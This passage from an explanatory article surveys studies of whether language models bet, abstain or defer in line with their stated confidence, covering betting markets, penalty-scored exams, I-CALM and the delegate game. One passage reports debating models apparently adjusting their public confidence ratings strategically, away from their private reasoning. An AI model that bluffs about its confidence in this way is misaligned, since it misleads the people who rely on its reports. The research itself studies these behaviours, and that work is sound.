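A model that takes the price as its own probability has no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt still makes it choose one. A model could also choose the wrong side by chance, because its new estimate may differ from its first. Smolin and Wilder had two other models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. When a model's confidence is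 close to the price, a shift of a few points can change which side it should take.

But neither explanation fits the bets very well. Pal and colleagues ran every question under both utilities, and the sides a model chose in the two runs were about 90% correlated. A model that chose at random, or whose estimate kept drifting across the price, would not repeat its choices so reliably, so most of the bets on the wrong side must have had a more stable cause.

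The models may have backed the outcome they thought more likely instead of the one that was underpriced. If a model is 90% sure of an event and the price is 95%, the better bet is No, which costs 5 cents for a 10% chance of winning a dollar. A model that backs what it expects to happen will choose Yes. The coin toss could not have revealed this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Sorting the Metaculus questions by whether the more likely side was also the underpriced one would test this explanation.

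The wording may have contributed too. The coin-toss prompt included example bets on both Yes and No, but the only example in the Metaculus prompt was a bet on Yes. A model that was biased towards the example would have made the same mistakes under both utilities.

The measure of belief could also be at fault. A model that gives an event a 40% chance should answer F when asked for T or F, and it may put nearly all its probability on that letter. Its log-probability confidence in the event is then close to zero, so by this measure it should bet on No at almost any price. But if the price is 30%, a model that believes the chance is 40% should bet on Yes. Across all their tests, Pal and colleagues found an average gap of 43 percentage points between log-probability confidence and accuracy, compared with 13 points for written probabilities.

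Written probabilities were much better calibrated, but the models bet against those as well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a similar gap between belief and action in games, even when the model has already stated its estimate. The mismatch therefore doesn't come only from reading beliefs from a model's internal workings. But a written estimate can still be a poor guide to whatever drives the model's decisions.

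Pal and colleagues think two explanations are plausible. The confidence measures may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief to measure. Their bets cannot distinguish between these explanations, and either would undermine the signed gap. Better measures might make the gap meaningful if the current ones are poor. If the model instead forms a new belief each time someone asks, it has no single confidence to understate.

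### Search tools and users who object

Pal and colleagues also looked at two decisions without explicit odds. In one, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliable and instructed the models to use it only if unsure. There was no penalty for searching, so a model aiming only for correct answers would have searched every time. How unsure a model must be before it searches depends on how it interprets the instruction, so a search doesn't show that its confidence was below any particular probability.

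The experimenters therefore checked only whether models searched less as their confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its questions that the model answered without searching. A correlation of 1 means searching always becomes rarer as confidence rises, and −1 means the reverse. Most correlations were moderately positive, but Mistral's was close to zero with written probabilities, as was Llama's with log-probabilities.

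In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should defend its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones. The questions covered code, short facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. With confidence measured by log-probability, the average consistency scores were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT models were the most consistent when challenged, although they had bet against their own confidence most of the time. A model's consistency in one kind of decision is evidently a weak predictor of its consistency in another.

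The scores also depended heavily on how the experimenters measured confidence. On short factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when they measured its confidence by repeated sampling and −0.89 when they used log-probabilities, although both calculations used the same decisions to stand firm or give way. The first score suggests that Llama acts fairly consistently with its confidence and the second that it does nearly the opposite, so at least one of the measures cannot be tracking the confidence behind those decisions.

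Asking a model to state its confidence can change how it behaves. In three open models, asking for a confidence percentage at the end of the first answer raised the consistency score by an average of 0.19 when confidence was measured by sampling, and by 0.01 when it was measured by log-probabilities. Instructing the models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about doubtful ones raised the score by 0.12 with sampling and 0.06 with log-probabilities.

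The weak average correlation between calibration and consistency, 0.17, averages quite different results. The four correlations for bets ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, while the two for searching were 0.46 and 0.69. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated but sometimes acted less consistently than much smaller models.

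### Betting in a fictional currency

The amount a model bets can indicate how confident it is, even if nobody asks it for a probability. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested this in a small pilot with preregistered hypotheses. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether each answer would be right. The predictors were given the questions and a short description of each answering model, but not its name.

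In the control condition, the forecasters only made predictions. In the betting condition, they started with a million units of a fictional currency called LLMCoin and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction. They won an amount equal to the stake if the prediction was correct and lost the stake if it was wrong. The questions came in four rounds, with results after each. Each forecaster completed three runs per condition, for a total of nine runs and 5,400 predictions per condition.

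The forecasters were right 81.5% of the time when betting and 79.1% in the control condition. With nine runs per condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). The betting prompt also addressed the model as an expert gambler, while the control prompt addressed it as a careful forecaster, so even a reliable difference would not show that the stakes had caused it.

The relationship between stakes and accuracy was much clearer.

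| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Some of this pattern comes from the rules. The stakes in a round could not add up to more than the forecaster's bankroll. With a million coins and 150 predictions in the first round, the average stake could not exceed about 6,700. By the fourth round the average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million, which allowed an average stake of nearly 29,000. Accuracy also rose, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last. Large stakes would therefore have coincided with high accuracy even if the forecasters had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round.

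However, timing cannot explain why the largest bets were right 98.8% of the time, well above the average for even the last round. The forecasters must have been picking out safer predictions.

Many of those predictions may have been easy to pick out. Four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, while the other two got 22% and 38%. A rule that predicts success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones, whatever the question, would be right 86.2% of the time. That is more accurate than the forecasters were overall in either condition, and about as accurate as they were in the last betting round. The rise in accuracy may be largely due to forecasters learning this rule from the results.

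Todasco concludes that betting produced a readable signal of confidence, which is a fair description of the table. But the pilot didn't collect probabilities, so we can't check whether the stakes agreed with what the models would have said. We also can't easily convert a stake into a probability, because the predictions in a round competed for the same coins. A large stake shows that a forecaster preferred that bet to others in the round, but not how sure the forecaster was.

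### Confidence bets with nothing at stake

The word "bet" sometimes describes an ordinary confidence rating. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately made a "confidence bet" from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The prompts encouraged the models to think of the numbers as dollars, which Prasad and Nguyen hoped would make them choose more carefully.

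The procedure as described has no odds, payoff or bankroll, so a model had nothing to lose whether it wrote 90 or 50. These numbers are therefore stated confidence and cannot serve as an independent check on it.

A debater's "bet" of 73 corresponds to 73% confidence only if we read the number as a stated probability. If the bets were real and paid even odds, a risk-neutral debater that thought it had a 73% chance of winning should stake all of its money. For a debater with logarithmic utility, a stake of $73 out of $100 would imply 86.5% confidence. A debater that thought its chance was exactly 50% would have nothing to gain from betting.

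As statements of confidence, the numbers are still too high. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, even though only one side can win a debate. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. Models debating copies of themselves started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When told in the prompt that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50% on average but still rose to 57.1%.

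In another version, each model could see its opponent's number. Average opening confidence hardly changed, at 63.5% compared with 64.1% when the numbers were private. Prasad and Nguyen also compared the ratings with the models' private written reasoning. When that reasoning included a numerical estimate, the rating differed from it in 9.4% of cases in debates between different models and in 20.4% when the ratings were public. They suggest that some models adjusted their public numbers strategically. That would be evidence of hedging or bluffing, but it comes from comparing two things the model wrote, with no wager involved.

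### What do newer models do?

The debates took place between February and May 2025, so they used models from about the same generation as those that Pal and colleagues tested. Experiments from 2026 cover newer models, but none exactly repeats the Metaculus test or includes the models that leading companies released in autumn 2026.

A model's betting profit or loss doesn't show whether it bets in line with the confidence it states. A model can bet exactly in line with its beliefs and still lose money if those beliefs are less accurate than the bookmaker's. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), models bet on a simulated season of English Premier League football. Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% and a rule requiring at least one bet on each match day also made losses more likely.

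In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four models searched the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could stake up to $100 of virtual money.

| Model | Bets placed | Correlation between stake and confidence | Bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
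| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | 0.85 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 0.54 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 0.53 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | −0.20 | 58% |

The best stake depends on how far a model's probability exceeds the price, so high confidence alone is no reason to bet. Under logarithmic utility, a model that gives a favourite a 70% chance should stake nothing if the price also implies 70%. If it gives an underdog a 30% chance and the price implies 20%, it should stake an eighth of its money. A model that followed this rule perfectly could easily stake more on the outcomes it thought less likely. So although Grok seemed to act on its confidence and Claude against it, their stakes alone may not show this.

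Ding and colleagues attribute Claude's negative correlation to bets of this kind, most of which lost. They call Grok's staking "Kelly-like", but that is hard to accept because the correlation between its stakes and its stated advantage over the market was only 0.13. Grok seems to have bet on whichever outcome it rated most likely, a habit that could explain many of the wrong-sided bets on Metaculus.

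The World Cup bets are also a weak test of whether models act on their own beliefs, because the models' probabilities closely tracked those implied by the market. For a win by the first-listed team, the correlations ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Each model also gave its probabilities and its bet in the same reply, so it could have adjusted one to match the other.

Outside betting, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models in text-based grid worlds. The models' reported uncertainty fell as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in their preferred action. Some failures came from how the models turned information into action, not from a lack of information.

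The most encouraging results come from Smolin and Wilder, who tested nine models ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. In separate prompts, it gave probabilities and decided whether to recommend bets at four different odds. The odds were not market prices, so the models could not use them as evidence about the answer.

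Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief at which each model was equally likely to accept or decline a bet. They based the scale of belief on the probabilities the model wrote down, so the estimates compare its bets with its stated confidence. Weaker models often required a higher probability than the odds justified before they would bet. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this reluctance and came closest to the correct thresholds.

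Stated confidence was also a good guide to the best models' other answers, with a single written probability providing over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder could get from all the other responses combined. For weak models it provided much less. The newer test is easier than the Metaculus one in at least one respect, because the model only has to accept or decline a bet on a stated event at stated odds, without choosing a side or a stake. The results therefore do not prove that the wrong-sided bets on Metaculus would disappear with a newer model.

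The odds were also generous. A winning bet earned 2, 4, 9 or 19 points and a losing bet lost 1 point, so the bets were worth taking above confidence levels of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that states 50% confidence should accept all of them, and so should one that is privately 80% confident. Distinguishing the two requires a bet that becomes worth taking at a confidence level between 50% and 80%.

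## Do models answer or abstain in line with the confidence they state?

A model that answers a question under a penalty for mistakes is betting on its answer. Under the negative marking described earlier, a penalty of L points gives an answer threshold of L/(1 + L), the confidence above which the model should answer. With a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 80%, so a model that states 50% confidence and still answers makes the same bet as the model in the opening example.

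This bet is simpler than the ones on Metaculus because there is no market price to learn from and the model does not have to choose a side or a stake. But chatbots routinely answer questions, so an answer may reflect habit rather than confidence. An experimenter can check for habit by raising the penalty for mistakes and seeing whether the model answers fewer questions, as it would if it were weighing the odds.

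### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues ran this check on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, using a test called RiskEval. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder. In each prompt, they explained the scoring, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100. They asked the model for its best answer and its confidence, and allowed it to reply "ABSTAIN". They did not tell it the answer threshold, which rises from 9% to 99% over that range of penalties.

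The abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered almost every question at penalties that made answering a terrible bet. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, but it shouldn't have, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare the decisions with the stated confidence. Write c for the stated confidence and t for the answer threshold. A model should answer if c ≥ t and abstain otherwise. *Policy consistency* is the share of questions on which it does so. *Normalised regret* also takes account of how bad the wrong decisions are:

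regret = |c − t| if the decision goes against c, and 0 if it does not.

For example, a model that is 60% sure and answers under a penalty of 10 can expect to lose 3.4 points. Dividing this loss by 1 + L (11 here) gives 0.31, the distance between 60% and the threshold of 90.9%. Without this division, the largest penalties would dominate the average.

If actual scores are put on the same scale, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − t on average, and abstaining is still worth zero. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if an outside rule had made its decisions, answering only when the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. These are the results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

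| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score with own decisions | Score with outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.19 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.26 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 0.12 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.40 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 0.49 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The mismatch is clearest for GPT-5-nano. The threshold was at least 91% and the model was 51% sure on average, so the outside rule abstained on almost every question, while the model itself abstained on only about a fifth.

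Even with the outside rule, all ten models scored below zero on the exam, so each would have done better by refusing every question, which scores zero. The rule improved their scores mainly by stopping them from answering, and it identified few answers worth giving. On GPQA Diamond, with the same penalties, the rule lifted three models above zero, but the best score was only 0.007.

High consistency can also result from overconfidence. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and always answered would be perfectly consistent, even if many of its answers were wrong. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the highest consistency in the table and the lowest score. Its stated confidence averaged 94%, which made most of its answers reasonable bets or nearly so, and its normalised regret was 0.025. Its main fault was that its stated confidence was too high.

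GPT-5-nano had the opposite problem on school mathematics. It stated 81% confidence on average but was right about 97% of the time. At penalties of 10 and above, it answered nearly every question, even when its stated confidence was too low to justify answering. It scored slightly better than the outside rule, which used the stated confidence to decide when to answer.

On the mathematics questions, the model stated 81% confidence but accepted bets that required at least 91%, a signed gap of ten points or more. Its stated confidence was too low, but the gap can't show that it privately knew better, because it was about as willing to answer when it didn't know the answer as when it did. The same model answered most of Humanity's Last Exam while stating 51% confidence, and even that was far too high.

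Another version of the prompt told models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, which simple prompting does not override.

### Can models work out the odds?

The models may have been aiming for the most points but unable to work out how to get them. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six 2024 models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. The models answered four-option questions in medicine, science and general knowledge under several scoring schemes. They could refuse any question and score zero for it.

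In the most extreme scoring scheme, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never gain anything. Yet on graduate-level science questions, the models refused to answer only 6% to 42% of the time, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with a gamble that had the same payoffs, such as four doors with a treasure behind one of them, and described it in 100 different wordings. The same models declined the gamble 93% to 99% of the time.

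Wu and colleagues infer that the models can reason about expected value but fail to combine it with other skills. To decide well, a model has to answer the question, judge how likely its answer is to be right, and weigh the payoffs by that probability. Listing these steps in a single prompt made little difference. Giving each step its own prompt and passing the output on to the next, which is called *prompt chaining*, helped a lot when wrong answers carried a large penalty.

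On the science questions, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight, the average score was −3.47 with the ordinary prompt, −3.43 with the steps listed and −1.31 with chaining. GPT-4o improved from −3.21 to −0.05. Two newer models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate prompts to do well. As in RiskEval, a model that refused every question would have scored zero.

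The diagnosis fits GPT-4o well. It explicitly calculated expected values 98% of the time under chaining, up from 2% when a single prompt listed the steps. It also kept answering when guessing was worthwhile, so it was responding to the payoffs.

It fits GPT-4o mini much less well. The model calculated expected values only 10% of the time under chaining, but its score still rose from −4.27 to −0.97. When a right answer earned eight points and a wrong one lost only one, chaining cut its score from 0.32 to 0.14, because the model refused questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average. Chaining seems to have made GPT-4o mini refuse more often in general, without making it much better at telling good bets from bad ones.

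The results under the extreme scheme also fit the diagnosis poorly. When a right answer earns nothing, refusing is the best choice at every level of confidence, so a model doesn't need to judge its confidence or combine it with anything. The models could make that choice when faced with doors but mostly failed to when faced with a question. A simpler explanation is that an exam question prompts an answer regardless of the scoring rules.

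OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* suggests where such a habit might come from. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so a blank is sure to score zero while a guess might score a point. With no penalty for a wrong answer, the answer threshold is also zero, and a model that doesn't know someone's birthday should still name a date for a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The paper of the same name, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), traces false answers to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, as well as to the later stages and the tests developers use to judge the result. If years of such tests have favoured models that always answer, one line about penalties in a prompt may not be enough to stop them guessing.

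Chaining has another drawback as a measure of confidence. The last prompt gives the model its own stated confidence and asks it to decide, so a good decision shows only that the model can apply a rule to a number. For example, chaining made GPT-4o refuse nearly every question when the penalty was eight points and the threshold for answering was 89%. With a penalty of four points and a threshold of 80%, it still answered most questions and scored −1.12. Most of its stated confidences must therefore have been between 80% and 89%, although it was right only about half the time, and its decisions reflected the same overconfidence.

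Without chaining, a model can also make the opposite mistake. In one sampled reply, a model was 95% sure of its answer and stood to gain one point or lose eight. Answering was worth 0.55 points on average, but the model abstained because it judged that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. It had compared the sizes of the payoffs without multiplying them by their probabilities. An experimenter who saw only the refusal would wrongly infer that the model was less than 89% sure.

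### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got models to abstain far more often by rewarding "I don't know". Under their standard prompt, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The model also has to state a confidence between 0 and 1, and the prompt lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

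A dislike of abstaining lowers the answer threshold, while a reward of k points for abstaining raises it to (L + k)/(1 + L), which is 70% when L = 1 and k = 0.4.

Whenever a model says "I don't know", the prompt also requires its best guess, which doesn't count towards the score but shows the experimenters which answer the model withheld. *Error capture* is the share of wrong answers that the model withheld, and *correct-answer retention* is the share of correct answers that it gave. A model that refused every question would have 100% error capture but zero retention, so a model needs to do well on both.

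The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini's error capture was 63.6% and its retention was 80.8%, which works out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

| | Best guess right | Best guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it as an answer | 364 | 200 |
| Said "I don't know" | 86 | 350 |

GPT-5 mini therefore withheld about 19% of the answers it would have got right. This doesn't show that it was concealing what it knew, because a calibrated model would withhold right answers too. If a calibrated model is 20% sure of each of 436 guesses, it should abstain on all of them, and about 87 will turn out to be right. GPT-5 mini's withheld guesses were right about 20% of the time, and its confidence in them clustered around 30%, both far below the 70% threshold. Withheld guesses that were right more than 70% of the time would be evidence of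 hidden knowledge.

The model stated its low confidence in those guesses just after writing "I don't know", so that confidence is not fully independent evidence, though this problem doesn't affect the 20% accuracy.

If anything, GPT-5 mini answered too often. Its answers were right 65% of the time, below the 70% at which answering would score as well as abstaining on average. It earned about 338 points per 1,000 questions, but would have earned 400 by saying "I don't know" to all of them. Part of the reason is overconfidence, as its stated confidence in the answers it gave was off by about 15 percentage points on average.

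With the principles and the confidence request in place, the model answered 56% of questions with payoffs and 76% without them. The size of the payoffs had much less effect than their presence. The next table gives GPT-5 mini's answer rate at different rewards for abstaining, with the penalty for a wrong answer fixed at one point.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Answered, without principles | Answered, with principles |
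|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | not tested |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 cut the answer rate by 16 percentage points. Quadrupling the reward cut it by only four more, and with the principles included, the rate rose slightly. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was spread over much of the scale, so the weak effect of the larger reward is hard to explain by the model rarely being between 60% and 90% sure.

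More extreme payoffs give a clearer result because they make the right decision more obvious. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the answer threshold rose from 70% to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 69% of the questions. When they instead raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points, abstaining became far better than even a certain right answer. The model abstained more but still answered about 43% of the questions.

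GPT-5 mini was much more likely to abstain when its best guess was wrong, so its choices carry information about what it knows. But those choices cannot be converted into a probability with the threshold formula, because the model was not using the threshold. If it answers at a reward of 0.8, the formula implies that it is at least 90% sure, but the results in the table suggest that it would have given much the same answers at a reward of 0.2.

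### Why did payoffs work in one test and not the other?

RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues, found that payoffs hardly affected abstention, while I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues, found a large effect. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect in I-CALM came from rewarding GPT-5 mini for abstaining, which RiskEval did not do. RiskEval varied only the penalty, and a hundredfold increase in the penalty made no difference in I-CALM either.

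This distinction shouldn't matter to a model that maximises expected points, since the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for abstaining affect its choice only by setting the confidence threshold for answering. A penalty of 4 with no reward gives a threshold of 80%, and so does a penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.6. Offering a reward may have led the models to treat "I don't know" as an acceptable reply, and the size of the reward may have had little effect.

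The rest of the wording probably mattered too. RiskEval asked for the model's "best answer" and offered "ABSTAIN" as the alternative. I-CALM told the model what to do if it truly didn't know. Zong and colleagues also tried a plain prompt that allowed "I don't know" but set no payoffs and asked for no confidence. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, about half as many as with the full I-CALM prompt. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 0.2%. Permission to abstain can therefore have a larger effect than announced payoffs.

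Asking a model to state its confidence seems to make it answer more often. When Zong and colleagues removed the confidence request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 56% to 25%. A model that has to state a confidence may be more inclined to give an answer to go with it. RiskEval's prompt also asked for a confidence, which may have contributed to its low abstention rates. This is another reason to collect choices and stated confidence in separate conversations.

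Differences between the models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini was in both tests. The questions may explain more. A model may notice that it doesn't recognise the name of an obscure film, whereas it can work through a hard science problem and usually reaches an answer. However, I-CALM also did badly on a harder set of factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified. GPT-5 mini answered 74% of them and got 87% of those answers wrong, despite the same 70% threshold.

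Zong and colleagues also compared each model's own decisions with an outside rule that gave the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. They collected the confidence ratings with a simpler prompt. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, the rule did slightly better, catching 66.0% of errors and keeping 82.2% of right answers. For Llama 3 8B, the model's own decisions were much better, keeping 81% of right answers against the rule's 64% and also catching more errors. The principles and payoffs in the I-CALM prompt may account for some of that advantage, so it doesn't prove that Llama's choices drew on confidence that its stated numbers left out.

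### Handing the question to a teammate

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report posted on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a test without penalties called the "Delegate Game". The model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then gets similar questions, and can answer each one itself or pass it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

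The game is close to a matching lottery. A correct answer earns the team one point whether the model or the teammate gives it, and the teammate's success rate is the known chance of winning. If a teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when it is more than 60% sure, whatever its attitude to risk.

The report compares the choices with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, not with its stated confidence. Eight of eleven models delegated well enough to raise their accuracy above what they had scored alone on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions.

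A model's score in the game also depends on how many questions it delegates, so the report calculates the correlation between a model's choice and its earlier result. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model kept exactly the questions it had got right. Most models had correlations above zero on every set of questions, but none exceeded 0.32. Part of the correlation may come from surface cues, such as a question's length, that help predict whether the model will get it right. For several models, a relationship remained after the analysis controlled for such cues.

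Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too few. The pattern was similar in a version with no teammate, where a model could only answer or pass, so misjudging the teammate is unlikely to be the cause. The report suggests that either poor calibration or a badly placed threshold could explain the pattern.

If GPT-4.1 keeps a question because it is too sure of its answer, the choice accurately reveals its confidence. But if it prefers to answer for itself, the choice makes it look surer than it is. Like any matching lottery, the game cannot rule out such a preference.

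The report also found that models tended to answer too readily on questions that required reasoning, especially when they had to write an answer instead of picking one from a list. This fits the contrast between RiskEval, which relied on mathematics and science, and I-CALM, which used short factual questions.

### How often do current models guess?

None of these experiments covers the models that leading companies released in autumn 2026, but *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge that deducts marks for wrong answers, has figures for them. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which it describes as how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. GPT-5 mini gave 200 wrong answers and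 436 abstentions per 1,000 questions on PopQA, which would be a rate of 31%.

In November 2026, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 50%, also at maximum effort. Google's models guessed much less, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, both at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

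Knowing more does not seem to stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly. The pattern was similar a year earlier, when Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy but guessed about three times as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku. The firm has since revised the test, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but the guessing rate fell so far from Gemini 2.5 Pro, at around 80% or higher, to Gemini 4 Argon that the revision is unlikely to explain the drop. How readily models guess can evidently change a great deal from one model to the next.

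These rates might be read as bets. The test's net score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many right answers as wrong ones. If a right answer adds as much as a wrong one subtracts and an abstention scores zero, the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. On that reading, GPT-6.2 Astra would have assigned each of its wrong answers at least a 50% chance of being right.

The reading holds only if the model has information about the payoffs and acts on it. The definitions of the rate and the score describe how Artificial Analysis marks an answer, but not what information about the marking the prompt gives the model. Without that information, the model has to assume some penalty for a mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra may guess more than Gemini 4 Argon because it is more confident in its wrong answers, or because it requires less confidence before answering. The rates also do not involve stated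 confidence, so they cannot show whether any of these models acts in line with it.

A model with a low hallucination rate may also be withholding correct answers. The rate treats every abstention as a question the model could not answer, but GPT-5 mini's forced guesses on PopQA were right about one time in five. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. To tell whether Gemini 4 Argon's 4% reflects good judgement or excessive caution, an experimenter would need to make it guess after each abstention and count the correct guesses.

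## How much does a model's choice reveal that its stated confidence does not?

An experimenter who infers a probability from a bet or an abstention has to assume something about the model's preferences. Yamin and colleagues avoid this assumption by testing whether any set of preferences could reconcile a model's decisions with its stated probabilities. They also know how each case turned out, so they can check whether a model's decision contains information about the outcome that its stated confidence does not.

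### A test that assumes no particular preferences

Suppose a model reads 300 patient descriptions. For each patient, it states the probability of illness in one conversation and decides whether to diagnose the illness in another.

| Stated probability of illness | Patients diagnosed | Of those, ill | Patients not diagnosed | Of those, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
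| 50% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| 80% | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |

The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 100 patients given a 50% chance of illness, 50 are ill. But within that group, 80% of the patients the model diagnosed with the illness have it, compared with 30% of the others. The model must have had some information separating these patients that its stated probabilities didn't reflect.

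The first condition is that a stated probability sums up everything the model knows that bears on its decision. Once we know the stated probability, learning the decision should not help us predict the outcome. The top and bottom rows meet this condition and the middle row does not. Yamin and colleagues measure the size of a failure by how much knowing the decision reduces the average squared error of a prediction. In the table, the error is 0.19 using the stated probability alone and 0.17 using the decision as well, a reduction of about 11%.

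The second condition is that decisions should shift in only one direction as stated confidence rises. The model in the table diagnoses 10%, 40% and then 90% of patients, so it passes. If it had diagnosed only 5% of the middle group, it would have failed, because no fixed preference makes diagnosis less attractive as illness becomes more likely and then more attractive again. A model whose diagnosis rate fell steadily would also pass, because the test does not assume a preference for diagnosing sick patients. A model that preferred to diagnose healthy patients could still be acting on its stated beliefs.

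When the model can also defer the decision, the shares of all three actions cannot rise together. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a weight, which is how much more the action is worth to the model if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy:

d(action) = u(action, ill) − u(action, healthy).

The test averages these weights over the actions the model takes at each level of stated confidence, and the average must not fall as stated confidence rises. The weights are unknown, so a computer program searches for a set that meets this condition, and the model fails only if no such set exists.

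### What passing the test proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a near-rational agent with the stated beliefs to have produced the data. Their near-rational agent does not always take the best action. It takes each action a with some probability q(a), and it chooses those probabilities to maximise

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action given the agent's belief. The cost C depends only on the mix of probabilities. It allows for erratic choices, and also for an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default way of behaving.

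Such an agent meets the first condition because the patient's details affect the formula only through the agent's belief. Two patients about whom the agent holds the same belief therefore have the same chance of a diagnosis, and which of them gets one is random and unrelated to who is ill. The same argument applies to agents who feel losses more than gains or who distort probabilities, so risk aversion cannot explain a failure to meet the condition.

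For the second condition, take two beliefs p and p′, with p′ higher, and let q and q′ be the agent's mixes of actions at each. Each mix is the best one for its own belief, so exchanging them cannot make the agent better off. Writing this as two inequalities and adding them cancels the costs and leaves

(p′ − p) × (D′ − D) ≥ 0,

where D and D′ are the average weights under the two mixes. Since p′ is higher than p, D′ cannot be lower than D.

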